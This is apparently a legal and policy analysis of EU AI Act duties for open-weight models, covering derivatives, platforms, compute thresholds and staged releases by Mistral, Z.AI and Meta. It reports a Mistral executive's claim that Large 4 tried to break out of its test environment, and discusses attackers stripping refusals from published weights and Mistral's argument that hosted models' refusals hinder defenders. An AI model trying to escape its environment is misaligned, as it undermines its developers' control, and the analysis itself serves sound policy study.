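Providers may try to settle responsibility by contract. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, suggests clauses for commercial models under which the modifier covers any fine the provider incurs because of the modifier's breach, or accepts limits on fine-tuning. It warns that an open model with such terms could lose its open-source exemption. That matters less for models with systemic risk, which do not qualify for the exemption. But the clauses do not determine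 who counts as a provider under the Act, and they do not help against a modifier the provider cannot identify.

### Platforms, hosts and product makers

Article 55 does not apply to a platform that only stores other people's models, because the platform is not normally their provider. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes cloud and model platforms as influential intermediaries that the Act "barely contemplates". Other EU law applies to platforms, notably the Digital Services Act, which requires hosting services to deal with notices of illegal content. But a model that does not refuse harmful requests is not obviously illegal, so a notice may not oblige the platform to remove it.

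Firms that run published weights on their own servers and sell access are not normally providers of the model, because the developer has already placed it on the market. If the developer has excluded the EU, a firm that builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider, but the guidelines do not discuss a firm that only sells access to the model itself.

Firms that build the model into products are usually providers of AI systems and have separate duties. According to Mayer Brown, new chatbots have had to disclose since 2 August 2026 that they are AI, and rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment take effect in December 2027. The Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 would treat a product as high-risk if its maker presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. A company that builds a general office assistant on an open-weight model could therefore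 take on more duties than it expected.

Makers of high-risk systems also need written agreements with their suppliers about information and assistance. Meyers and colleagues note that suppliers of open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. An open-weight developer may therefore owe agreements to companies it does not know. If the developer breaks its duties, a company that builds on the model can complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2).

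| Actor | Duties under the AI Act | What it could do about a harmful derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Original provider | Anticipate cheap derivatives, monitor, report serious incidents | Ask others to remove or block it |
| Modifier below the threshold | None as a model provider | Keep it private or take it down |
| Modifier above the threshold | Article 55, if the original has systemic risk | Keep it private or take it down |
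| Platform that stores weights | None for the models it stores | Delete it from the site |
| Firm that runs the model for others | None for the model; system rules if it offers an application | Filter, log, refuse customers or stop the service |
| Product maker | Rules for AI systems, strictest for high-risk uses | Add filters or choose another model |

The platform could remove a harmful derivative, and the firm that runs the derivative could block its use, but Article 55 requires neither to do so. The AI Office supervises models, but national authorities enforce the rules for most products that other companies build on them, according to Mondaq. If a small firm's product contains a harmful derivative, a national authority may be able to act against the product while the weights stay online.

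### Proposals to share the duties

According to Tse and colleagues, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, addressed this problem in its 2024 guidance. The guidance listed model providers, adapters, hosting services and application developers as relevant parties, each with different means of reducing risk. It placed no legal duties on them.

Meyers and colleagues want the law to require cooperation. Before release, they see value in making one actor primarily responsible, since otherwise several companies would repeat the same checks. After release, they think every actor should have to share the information that others need to meet their obligations and resolve incidents. They propose guidance from the AI Office, templates, possibly a way to settle disputes, and a common system for sharing incident reports. Amazon and Microsoft, which both run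 model platforms, are among the CERRE members that supported the project, though CERRE states that they are not responsible for its contents. The main recommendations concern sharing information and would not require a platform to delete anything.

Tse and colleagues want platforms to do more. They see identity checks and usage monitoring moving from developers to platforms and companies that deploy models. They consider intermediate-risk releases tolerable only if both developers and hosting platforms take measures. Z.AI, which co-wrote their framework, publishes weights itself and would benefit if others shared the burden. The framework does not settle who is responsible when somebody modifies a model for harmful purposes.

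Platforms can object that they are badly placed to judge models. Xu and colleagues counted more than two million public repositories on Hugging Face, and a worst-case test of a single large model can take specialists weeks. Researchers also upload models that don't refuse harmful requests, to study attacks or build better defences, and a platform that feared fines would probably delete those too. Strict rules might push uploaders to file-sharing networks with no accountable operator.

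Sharing duties can also weaken them. If the developer, the platform and the host must all prevent the same harm, each can blame the others when it happens. Meyers and colleagues recognise this danger and propose requiring cooperation after release. That might help the parties reconstruct an incident, but it would not establish which of them should have prevented it.

Lowering the compute threshold would cover more modifiers but would mostly burden the wrong people. To cover the fine-tune in the example, the Commission would have to lower the threshold by a factor of more than 800,000, which would also cover ordinary companies that adapt models to their own documents. A rule for people who deliberately remove safeguards and distribute the result would be more precise, but regulators would have to identify those people and exempt research.

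A narrower duty on platforms would avoid some of these problems. The AI Office or the original provider would identify a specific derivative of a systemic-risk model and supply evidence that it is dangerous, and the platform would have to respond within a fixed time. The platform would not need to search or test its whole collection, and uploaders could contest a mistaken removal. The duty would not cover private copies. Article 55 applies only to providers, so the Commission could not create this duty through guidelines. The EU would have to amend the Act or pass a separate law.

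## Can an open-weight provider comply, in law and in practice?

The EU has not created such a duty for platforms, so the original provider has to meet Article 55 with whatever means it has left. Commentators disagree about whether it can, and whether compliance would make anyone safer. Several developers released strong open-weight models in 2026, while the duties already applied, and their conduct provides evidence on some of these arguments.

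### A decision that comes before publication

The wording of the Code supports the view that compliance is possible. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. It makes that decision while the weights are still private, when an open-weight provider has as much control over them as any other provider has over its own. Later measures mostly call for what is "appropriate", and a method that cannot work on other people's computers is hardly appropriate. On this reading, the provider complies by deciding carefully, documenting the decision and then using the methods that still work after release.

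In *Beyond the Binary*, written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain that developers can hardly monitor open weights after release, so the Code encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and telling downstream users about the risks. The Code also treats public download as ordinary. Measure 3.5 accepts it as a way of giving evaluators access, and Commitment 6 ends when it happens. The drafters would have had no reason to write either provision if they had wanted to rule out open release.

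In the statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting acknowledged difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, but called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world". In one of its recitals, the signatories agree that if a provider can show equal or better safety through other, more efficient means, others should consider adopting them. An open-weight provider could try to use this added flexibility for methods that depend on outside scrutiny.

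By definition, however, an "appropriate" measure has to serve its purpose, and the purpose of monitoring is to show whether a risk may have become unacceptable. If no method available to a provider can show that, doing what is feasible does not clearly fulfil the measure. The provider can deal with this only before release, by allowing for poor monitoring in its safety margin. The duties are coherent if it does so, but an open-weight provider then needs a wider margin than a host with the same model.

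### Paperwork or an unstated ban

Critics can reply that monitoring, reporting and correction make sense only for a company that runs its own model. Tse and colleagues encountered this problem when they adapted a framework that Concordia AI had written with Shanghai AI Lab for frontier models in general. Many of its procedures assume that the developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release, so Tse and colleagues had to find and replace each of these for open weights. The Code has no companion text for open weights, so every open-weight provider has to work out the replacements itself.

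Providers may comply only on paper. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable*, argues that the Act's rules for open-source AI risk "mistaking documentation for accountability". Providers assess themselves, and he doubts regulators have the means to check what they write. He compares the Act with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Eight years after that regulation took effect, nearly three quarters of data protection professionals in the EU believed an investigation would find their own company in violation. He also reports that 97% of Chinese open models have permissive licences but only 12% disclose basic information about their training data. That gap concerns the exemption for open-source models, which systemic-risk models cannot use, so it is only indirect evidence about Article 55.

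The other possible result is an unstated ban. A provider might conclude that it can never safely publish a model, because it must keep the risks acceptable for as long as people use the model and cannot correct their copies. Neither Cerqueira Da Costa nor Tse and colleagues draw this conclusion, but a strict reading of the later duties leads to it.

Cerqueira Da Costa's complaint about paperwork is weakest for a provider's claims about what its model can do, because the AI Office, or any laboratory with enough hardware, can download the weights and repeat the tests. Examining a hosted model as closely requires the company's cooperation. The complaint also dates from April 2026, before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. It is much more convincing about monitoring. If a provider reports that it searched public forums and found no misuse, the AI Office can check that it searched, but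 not whether anybody misused a private copy.

The claim of an unstated ban does not fit the text. Measure 4.2 stops a release only if the signatory judges the risks unacceptable or can foresee that they soon will be, and it applies to hosted and published models alike. The effects differ because a host can count on safeguards that work only on its own servers:

| What the model can do without its safeguards | Hosted release | Open release |
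|---|---|---|
| Too little to exceed the signatory's limit | Permitted | Permitted |
| Enough to exceed the limit, though filters and account controls would keep the risk acceptable | Permitted | Not permitted |
| So much that no available safeguard would keep the risk acceptable | Not permitted | Not permitted |

The Code therefore prevents providers from openly releasing the weights of some models that it would allow them to host. This restriction comes from an explicit rule, which does not affect models in the first row. OpenAI's worst-case test placed gpt-oss in that row, at least by the company's own standards. Critics can fairly say that more models will fall into the middle row as capabilities grow, unless researchers find safeguards that survive tampering.

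### How capable is too capable?

The Code does not give a number for the limit. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act generally leaves private companies to decide what systemic risk means, and the tiers in Measure 4.1 are a clear case. Two signatories could test the same model, get the same scores and reach opposite decisions about publishing it.

The Code's descriptions of the four specified risks indicate where a limit could reasonably lie. For weapons and cyberattacks, they include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors. OpenAI's "High" level in biology, which concerns help for novices, is one concrete version of this. A model would reach a comparable level in hacking if it let a small group carry out attacks on critical systems that used to require a team of experts. An open-weight model would have to stay below such levels even after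 an attacker has removed its refusals and trained it further.

How soon open models reach those levels depends partly on how far they trail hosted ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had restricted access to their most cyber-capable systems. If the 2024 estimate still held, open models would match those systems between March 2027 and August 2028. This projection is rough because the gap has changed since 2024.

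On some tests of cybersecurity, the gap had already closed by October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* sets out results from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, whose Cyber Index combines three tests:

| Model | Form of release | Cyber Index | CWE-Bench | DeepsecBench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | Hosted | 56 | 68% | 27% | 74% |
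| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Open weights | 56 | 63% | 26% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Hosted | 53 | 57% | 24% | 78% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Open weights | 50 | 56% | 20% | 74% |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | Hosted at the time of the test | 50 | 51% | 16% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hosted | 33 | 63% | 37% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Hosted | 29 | 58% | 27% | 1% |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have low totals because they declined some tasks. On DeepsecBench, GPT-6 Astra was well ahead of every open model, so the best hosted models may be more capable than the index suggests. But users of a hosted model have to get past its refusals, while anyone can remove them from published weights. An attacker may therefore find a somewhat weaker open model more useful than a hosted one.

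The same refusals inconvenience defenders, and Mistral, the French developer of Large 4, uses this as a selling point. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reports Mistral's claim that its model solved 93% of Cybench, a set of security-competition challenges, while the two hosted models scored near zero because they refused parts of the task. Mistral argues that defending software often starts with proving that a flaw is real, which refusals can prevent.

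None of these scores shows that a model has crossed a signatory's limit. A competition puzzle or a prepared program is easier to attack than a hospital's live network, as OpenAI's results for gpt-oss on simulated networks suggested. But the scores make it hard to assume that an open model is safe just because it trails the frontier. A signatory whose model scores as well as the best hosted ones needs to run realistic attack tests on a version that does not refuse requests before it publishes the weights.

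### Which strong open models the duties reach

Article 55 may not apply to some of these models at all. The presumption of high-impact capabilities depends on training compute, and many strong open models keep that low by using a mixture of experts. In this design, only a small part of the network works on each piece of text. Training compute depends on the active part, so under the approximation of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 52 billion active parameters reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 5.2 × 10¹⁰), or about 32 trillion tokens. Tom's Hardware gives the active parameters and the scores on Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index for six models, from which the same calculation follows:

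| Model | Intelligence Index | Active parameters | Training tokens needed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 46 | 42 billion | 40 trillion |
| GLM-5.3 | 45 | 40 billion | 42 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 44 | 104 billion | 16 trillion |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42 | 18 billion | 93 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39 | 16 billion | 104 trillion |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | 38 | 49 to 52 billion | 32 to 34 trillion |

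The last column is a threshold, not an estimate of how much text the developers used. Developers may cross the compute threshold with less text, because the Commission also counts other compute, including that used to generate training data. Still, GLM-5.3-Flash scores higher than Large 4 with about a third of its active parameters. The compute threshold is a poor guide to which open models are most capable, and some of the strongest may fall below it.

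The Commission can still designate such a model, but only if it finds that the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That is harder to show for open models that trail on most tests. Until the Commission designates the model, the provider owes none of the four duties for it, and the question of a ban does not arise.

### How Mistral released Large 4

Mistral offers the best chance to observe a European signatory publishing a large model. *GPAI Code of Practice*, an August 2025 comment by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that contributed to drafting the Code, lists Mistral as a signatory.

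Mistral released Large 4 in stages. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reports that Mistral opened a preview through its API on 6 October 2026, monitored access and automatically blocked malicious requests. A second, private API let leading cybersecurity firms and state authorities test the model's hacking abilities in more depth. Cybernews adds that these testers received a version with fewer safety restrictions. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the company published the weights on Hugging Face on 29 October, two days later than planned.

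This sequence follows the Code's suggestions to stage access and to test a version with few safeguards. It also left regulators very little time. If Large 4 is a systemic-risk model, the preview probably counted as placing it on the market. Mistral could then have sent an interim report at once and the full Model Report 15 business days later, on 27 October, the planned publication date. The interim report would have had to justify the release, but the AI Office might not have seen the supporting test results until the decision became irreversible.

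When it announced the preview, the company also promised to release the weights by the end of the month, although the outside testers had not yet finished. ITPro reports that the company planned to publish the weights once the security tests were complete. But staged release protects people only if the provider is prepared to stop at any stage, and a company that has already announced a date will find it harder to withhold the weights after a bad result.

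Mistral was also still training the model during the preview, and Journal du Net expected the published version to perform better. For a systemic-risk model, Measure 7.6 would require the company to finish a new assessment of that change before release, so tests of the preview alone would not have been enough.

Mistral's Large 4 may not be a systemic-risk model. news.at, which drew on Mistral's announcement and model card, reports that the company's documents leave the model's classification under the AI Act unclear. The article mentions no safety framework or Model Report summary. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that Mistral had published only a framework for moderating inputs, without further testing of capabilities. This does not prove a breach, because a signatory has to send its Framework and Model Reports to the AI Office but, under Measure 10.2, publishes summaries only "if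 and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what Mistral has told the regulator.

Mistral's published safety figure is of limited use for judging the risk from altered copies, because it describes the model as released. According to news.at, the company says Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, the highest share measured among open models. Mistral also acknowledges that the model could make real attacks easier and says it adapted its safeguards accordingly, but this reassures its API customers more than people worried about altered copies. The outside testers' results with the less restricted version would be more informative.

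Cybernews also reports that Pierre Stock, a vice president at Mistral, said the model had tried to go beyond its test environment, but that the company had expected this and prevented it. This bears on loss of control, which Tse and colleagues leave out of their framework for lack of evidence that open release makes it worse. Mistral's account does not refute them, but Mistral contained the model in its own test environment, and people who download the weights have to build their own.

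Stock also presented the permanence of open weights as an advantage. He told Journal du Net that cutting off access is much harder once copies exist across the internet, which guarantees that customers will keep the model. Customers who fear losing access to a foreign service have good reason to value this. But a provider that advertises permanence cannot later treat it as an unforeseen obstacle to correcting the model, and has to include it in the risk assessment from the start.

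Mistral did keep one means of influence that many open-weight providers give up. Its modified MIT licence lets people run, adapt and commercially use the model, but requires a separate agreement to offer it to others as a service. All the examples in the model card use eight graphics processors, so many users will probably depend on hosted services. Mistral could use these agreements to require hosts to keep logs, report abuse and stop serving the model on request. This would let it monitor some use and carry out something close to a recall for part of the market, though it still couldn't reach criminals with their own hardware.

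### Z.AI's lower thresholds and three zones

Z.AI's approach is better documented, because the company helped to write the framework with Concordia AI. The framework adopts the limits that Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab had set for frontier models in general, but changes how close an open model may come to them. Tse and colleagues recommend treating an open-weight model as having crossed a threshold when the released version shows a lower level of capability than would count for a hosted model, because more kinds of people can access the weights and nobody controls the conditions of use.

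The framework does not specify how much lower the threshold should be. Suppose the limit is a score of 50 on a biology test, and a new open model scores 40 as published but 55 after an attacker trains it further. The model looks safe if it is tested only as published. To catch it, the developer would have to lower the limit for that test by the 15 points an attacker can add, to 35.

But if testers have already trained the model as an attacker would, they can compare the resulting 55 directly with the limit of 50. Subtracting another 15 points would count the same danger twice. A smaller deduction would still be reasonable, to account for how many people have access and how many years copies will circulate. Because the Code requires testers to bring out a model's full capabilities whether the provider hosts it or publishes it, a signatory should add only the smaller deduction to its safety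 margin.

Tse and colleagues then sort models into three zones, which correspond roughly to decisions under the Code:

| Zone | What the framework recommends | Closest match in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Publish the weights, provided that the risk stays broadly acceptable even for altered versions | Risks acceptable under Measure 4.2 |
| Yellow | Restrict or stage the release, for example through a hosted service or access for vetted researchers | Staged access under Measure 5.1 |
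| Red | Suspend the release until a new evaluation | No release under Measure 4.2 |

The green-zone condition is stricter than a check of the published version because it covers uncensored and maliciously trained derivatives. The yellow zone is less precise. A staged release can end with publication, which removes the restrictions that made the risk tolerable, but the framework does not expressly require the developer to show that the model has moved into the green zone by then. A signatory would need to show the equivalent because Measure 4.2 applies to the risk that remains after the last stage.

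Tse and colleagues illustrate the choice of a release channel with Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3. Z.AI justified the staging by citing dual-use risks, meaning that the same abilities can serve harmless and harmful purposes. The framework does not give the zone in which Z.AI placed the model or the scores behind the decision, so it documents the procedure but not the reasoning. Its account relies on Z.AI's own statement of August 2026.

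Tse and colleagues make one recommendation that would improve on the Code. They want developers to test again after any material change, including a change in the "release mode". The Code leaves open whether a provider that moves from a hosted service to published weights needs a new assessment, and this recommendation would require one. Mistral would have had to test Large 4 again for publication even if it had not trained the model further.

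In other respects, following the framework would not be enough to satisfy the Code. Besides leaving out loss of control, it invites developers to weigh the added risk of open release against the added benefit, a comparison the Code's test for acceptable risk does not mention. It also makes thresholds depend on society's resilience, so a release could become acceptable once defences improve. The Code lets signatories add such factors to their capability tiers, but the tiers must be measurable. Resilience also differs between countries, and the weights reach all of them at once, so a threshold based on the best-prepared country would be too high for the others.

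### Meta and Thinking Machines Lab

Meta has published the weights of many of its models but did not sign the Code, so it has to show compliance in another way for any systemic-risk model it places on the EU market. ALLAI reported in August 2025 that Meta declined because it feared that signing could harm AI innovation in Europe.

Tse and colleagues cite Meta's own safety framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, when they write that developers themselves acknowledge how underdeveloped the monitoring of open-weight models is after release. Admitting this is more useful to a regulator than an empty monitoring plan, but it does not replace the duty to mitigate risk during use. A provider that knows it will learn little after release needs correspondingly better evidence beforehand. Özcan and colleagues found such evidence lacking in 2025, because Meta had released its most advanced open-weight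 series at the time without a public assessment against its own framework, which contained no commitment to publish one.

A company that finds the EU rules too burdensome can also keep its models off the EU market. Cerqueira Da Costa recounts that Meta declined to officially release certain models in the EU, and that people there could still easily get them through Ollama, a tool for downloading and running open models. His example concerns data protection, but a developer could avoid Article 55 in the same way by clearly excluding the EU. People there might then use a model for which nobody owed the AI Office an assessment.

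The American AI company Thinking Machines Lab published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* in July 2026. Tse and colleagues cite it for the points that defenders can adapt open models and run them on their own systems, and that gradual release lets developers and defenders watch how people take up a model at each step. The second point holds best before the weights are published. Afterwards, a developer can still track downloads and public derivatives, but it can no longer return to an earlier stage of release.

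Mistral, which signed the Code, and Z.AI, which developed its approach outside it, both released their models in stages. This suggests that staging is commercially practical, even for companies that compete on openness. But two releases cannot show how often a developer would withhold the weights after a bad result.

### Should somebody else decide before release?

Some critics accept that a provider can comply but think compliance protects too little. ALLAI objects above all to letting companies decide which systemic risks are acceptable. It thinks governments and courts should judge these risks to safety and democracy, and that no systemic risk is acceptable. As long as the Code keeps the concept of acceptable systemic risk, ALLAI wants providers to show what public benefit justifies a release.

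Özcan and colleagues propose a graded system in which developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate its risks. They point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. Carey similarly criticises the Act for delegating the meaning of systemic risk to companies. These objections matter more for open-weight models because a regulator who disagrees with a provider's judgement after publication cannot undo the release.

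ALLAI overstates its case when it writes that the Code does not require reporting on a specific model before deployment. Commitment 7 requires this, and ALLAI's own summary mentions the requirement. ALLAI could accurately object that nobody has to approve the report and that the full version may arrive 15 business days late.

The position that no systemic risk is acceptable also conflicts with the Act. The Act defines a class of models by their systemic risk and requires providers to assess and mitigate that risk, which implies that such models may be on the market. Taken literally, ALLAI's standard would prohibit hosted models as well as open ones.

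Approval by the AI Office would fit the Act's aims better, but the office would need a standard to apply. Özcan and colleagues report that no commonly adopted standard exists for when a developer should publish advanced models. Without one, officials would have the same discretion that companies have now. They would have the advantage of no commercial interest in the decision, but they would face the same scientific uncertainty. An approval rule would also restrict European companies more than foreign ones. Mistral, for example, would have had to wait for permission while its customers could download stronger Chinese models.

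A fixed waiting period would be less drastic. A provider would send the AI Office the complete Model Report and wait perhaps 30 business days before publishing the weights. For Large 4, a report sent on 6 October would have delayed publication until mid-November. The AI Office could use that time to ask questions or request restrictions, and if it did not respond, the release could go ahead. The chairs and vice-chairs recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, and a review could add this rule. Meanwhile, a signatory can adopt it voluntarily.

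### Does the law burden the wrong company?

The last criticism concerns who carries the duties. Tse and colleagues argue that after release, oversight in practice happens on the platforms that store weights and the services that run them. Carey identifies a related gap in the Act's distinction between models and systems. The Act recognises systemic risk in the model, but the harm occurs through systems, which may escape meaningful oversight unless they fall into a high-risk category.

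Cerqueira Da Costa adds that the EU may be unable to enforce its rules against the provider at all. A developer without offices, assets or revenue in the EU loses little by ignoring them, and he gives the developers of the Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi as examples. He compares such developers with Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that refused to pay fines of about €100 million from five European regulators.

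Cybernews reports that Mistral began offering Z.AI's GLM-5.3 to its own customers in August 2026. The AI Office can easily reach Mistral, but a company that only runs another developer's model has no Article 55 duties for it. Those duties remain with Z.AI in Beijing. Still, a Chinese open model can reach European customers commercially this way. A developer that wants European companies to keep offering its models has a reason to answer the AI Office, even if it has no office in Europe.

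The Act also requires providers outside the EU to appoint an EU representative, and the open-source exemption from this rule does not cover systemic-risk models. A developer determined to ignore the law could ignore this requirement too. But the Commission sent information requests to Chinese companies, among others, in August, so it is not treating them as beyond its reach. EU bodies can also test published models without their developers' help. These requests and tests can provide evidence about a published model, but they do not determine whether its provider has complied with Article 55.

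Even where the EU can reach a host or platform more easily, moving the duties there would not solve the problem. A platform receives the finished weights, so it cannot filter the training data, and it usually knows less than the developer about how the model behaves without refusals. By the time it detects a dangerous derivative, others may have copied it. Only the developer can choose to keep the weights private. The criticism therefore supports giving hosts and platforms duties of their own, but it does little to justify relieving the provider of the assessment before release.
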